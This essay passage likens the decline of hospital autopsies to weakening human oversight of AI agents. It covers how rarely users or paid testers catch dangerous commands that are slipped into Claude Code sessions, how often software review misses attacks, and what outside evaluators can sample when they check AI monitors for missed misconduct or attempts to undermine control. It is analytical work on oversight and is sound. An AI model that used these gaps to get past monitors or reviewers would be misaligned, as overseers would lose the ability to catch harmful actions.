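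The evidence for this loop is circumstantial. Doctors in 1984 were less interested in autopsies than doctors in 1975 and, without good reason, more confident in their diagnoses. But new scans could have caused both changes even if the autopsy rate had stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the autopsy rate at some hospitals and see whether doctors' confidence changed too.

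### Do autopsies improve care?

Patients may have lost little when hospitals cut back on autopsies. AHRQ found no study testing whether telling doctors about autopsy findings improves their work, so its reviewers couldn't calculate whether autopsies were worth their cost. Thirteen years later, van den Tweel and Wittekind still knew of no study showing that autopsies directly benefit patients. They described most autopsy reports as "orphan data" that nobody analyzes systematically. Paying for more autopsies won't help if hospitals ignore the reports they already have. AHRQ likewise wrote that it was unclear how much hospitals needed more autopsies and how much they needed to make better use of existing ones.

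Still, this lack of studies is not evidence that autopsies have no effect. Allen gives two examples of autopsies that changed treatment. At Johns Hopkins, doctors used autopsy findings on infections that patients caught in the hospital to change which antibiotics they prescribed. The pathologist Renu Virmani and colleagues studied about 250 stents, the metal tubes that hold arteries open, taken from autopsies. They found that a type designed to reduce the risk of blood clots could delay healing and cause fatal reactions in certain patients. Patients who get these stents now have to take blood thinners for a year.

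These are anecdotes from people who want more autopsies. But a trial that compared hospitals with and without autopsy feedback could easily have missed the benefit of the stent research, because the research changed treatment at both kinds of hospital.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people used it. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to the news site The Decoder, and this share rose steadily with experience.

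Growing trust is one explanation for the decline in checking. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, suggests that users may also be adjusting the product to suit preferences for greater independence. People who have used the agent hundreds of times are also a selected group, because some of those who distrusted it will have stopped using it.

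Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, especially when something seemed unusual, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports. So they were still paying attention, but they had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong, much as doctors request autopsies when a death puzzles them.

Even users who approve each action may not be checking it. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, and argues for having software review the actions instead. The 97% alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve almost everything if almost everything were safe. The 25% of interactive sessions that start in a mode that skips permission checks are stronger evidence.

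Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also tested the software on the same commands. The table shows the combinations that can be worked out from Anthropic's figures.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | All |
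|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the software caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop could be due to selection, if the testers who got through the most requests also read them least carefully.

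The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Having a person review everything the software allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. However, they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Real users might do better or worse than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better to match the software on commands like these.

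Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because it covers only sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which software reviewed the actions. If the system flagged sessions with software review 2.6 times as often as those with manual approval, the rate of serious harm found per session would be the same for both.

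In August 2026, Anthropic made review by software the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Unlike users who click through requests, the software applies the same check to every action it reviews. But someone still has to check a random sample of the actions it allows. It missed 7% of synthetic attacks in a test, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same rate in real use.

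### A falling share and a rising number

Autopsies fell both in number and as a share of deaths from disease. With AI-written code, the share that people review can fall while the number of reviews rises. At the company where developers doubled their output with AI, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but the number reviewed per developer rose from about 19 to about 30 a month because there were many more changes. The number that nobody reviewed rose much faster, from about 2 to about 14.

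The company needs to worry about those 14 if it relies on reviewers to stop faulty code. If it only wants to know how often its code is faulty, 30 reviews per developer are more than enough, provided it chooses the changes at random. But people probably skip the changes that look safe.

According to Allen, more than 684,000 Americans over 60 died in hospitals in 2008, and pathologists autopsied 2.3% of them, or about 15,700 people. That was enough for a good national estimate of how often deaths in this group involved a major error, but the sample wasn't random, because doctors and families chose which patients to autopsy. If it had been random and 10% of the deaths involved a major error, the autopsies would have measured the rate to within about half a percentage point.

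A single hospital with 500 deaths a year and a 5% autopsy rate would still get only 25 cases a year, far too few to tell a 10% error rate from a 20% one.

### Quotas, funding and regional centers

The simplest remedy is to require checks of a random sample, as Britain's Royal College of Pathologists did in 1991 when it suggested autopsying 10% of unproblematic deaths, chosen at random. An AI company could commit to having people read 1,000 random outputs a month. The number of checks would then stay the same even if developers became more confident or reviewers went months without finding a serious mistake.

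US proposals have mostly set targets for the number of autopsies. In 1999 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, suggested rewarding hospitals that met a target autopsy rate and penalizing those that didn't. This would probably have produced more autopsies, but hospitals could still have chosen which deaths to examine, as they could under the old quota.

The commission also recommended paying pathologists directly for each autopsy, which would remove a hospital's financial reason to avoid autopsies. By 2011 Medicare had not acted on either idea. An official told Allen that hospitals' use of autopsies was outside the agency's responsibilities. A national random sample wouldn't be very expensive. At $1,275 each, 5,000 autopsies would cost about $6 million, or $15 million if the true cost is $3,000 each. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate a 10% error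 rate to within about 0.8 percentage points.

*The vanishing nonforensic autopsy* (Shojania and Burton, 2008) discusses regional centers that would each perform many autopsies. Pathologists there would get the practice they now lack, and small hospitals wouldn't need their own facilities. But if doctors still chose which deaths to send, the centers would produce better autopsies of the same unrepresentative cases.

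AHRQ suggested a more direct way to deal with selection. A funder would pay a few hospitals with different kinds of patients to autopsy most of their dead, using the same procedures and definitions of error. Within those hospitals, doctors' choices about which patients to autopsy would hardly affect the results. The choice of hospitals could still bias them, since those that volunteered might be better than average at diagnosis. Families could also refuse autopsies, and funding for pathologists wouldn't prevent that.

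AI companies can randomly sample their own records much more easily, although privacy rules may put some off limits. But a company that checks its own systems also decides what to look for and what to publish. Outside evaluators could help if they can choose which outputs to examine.

### What outside evaluators can examine

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. So whether METR can draw a random sample of, say, all internal agent sessions depends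 on what those teams can see.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the first results, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and said which ones rested on redacted evidence, but readers can't judge that evidence themselves.

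Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal authority to inspect, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026, but the terms OpenAI announced in November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The other three will assess how models behave and how well OpenAI detects misconduct.

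METR's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), come closest to allowing an independent random sample. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities and can sample versions of the model, records of what the model did, and the monitors' results. If it can sample those records at random, it could estimate how much the monitors missed during that run, but not what they miss when employees or customers use the finished model.

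Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine human control during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised access to selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors". Apollo would also need a sample of unflagged sessions to estimate what the monitors missed.

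Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review selected tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can read "a large number of transcripts" from past training and testing, but doesn't say who will choose them. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

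Critics object to other limits too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. These limits affect what evaluators find as well as how they count it, because employees can point out problems that evaluators wouldn't have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

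European regulators can examine a model without the company's invitation. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Companies that refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore write its own test questions and give a model a random selection of them. But access to a model doesn't include records of what it did for users. The Commission might try to obtain those through its power to demand documents and other information, though the provisions don't mention usage records.

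| Evaluator | What it can examine | Can it draw its own random sample? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Only if those teams' access allows it |
| METR at OpenAI | Models, records and monitoring results from one training run | Apparently yes, within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | In the first stage, selected models and data, and flagged behavior | OpenAI's list for that stage doesn't include one |
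| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests and many transcripts | Unclear for those transcripts; OpenAI decides on anything more |
| European Commission | General-purpose models under the AI Act | Yes for answers to its own questions, but no explicit right for real use |

None of these arrangements clearly gives an outsider the right to a random sample of what agents do in real use. But Transluce's terms allow it to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined, so if it asked for a random sample of internal sessions and OpenAI refused, Transluce could tell the public.
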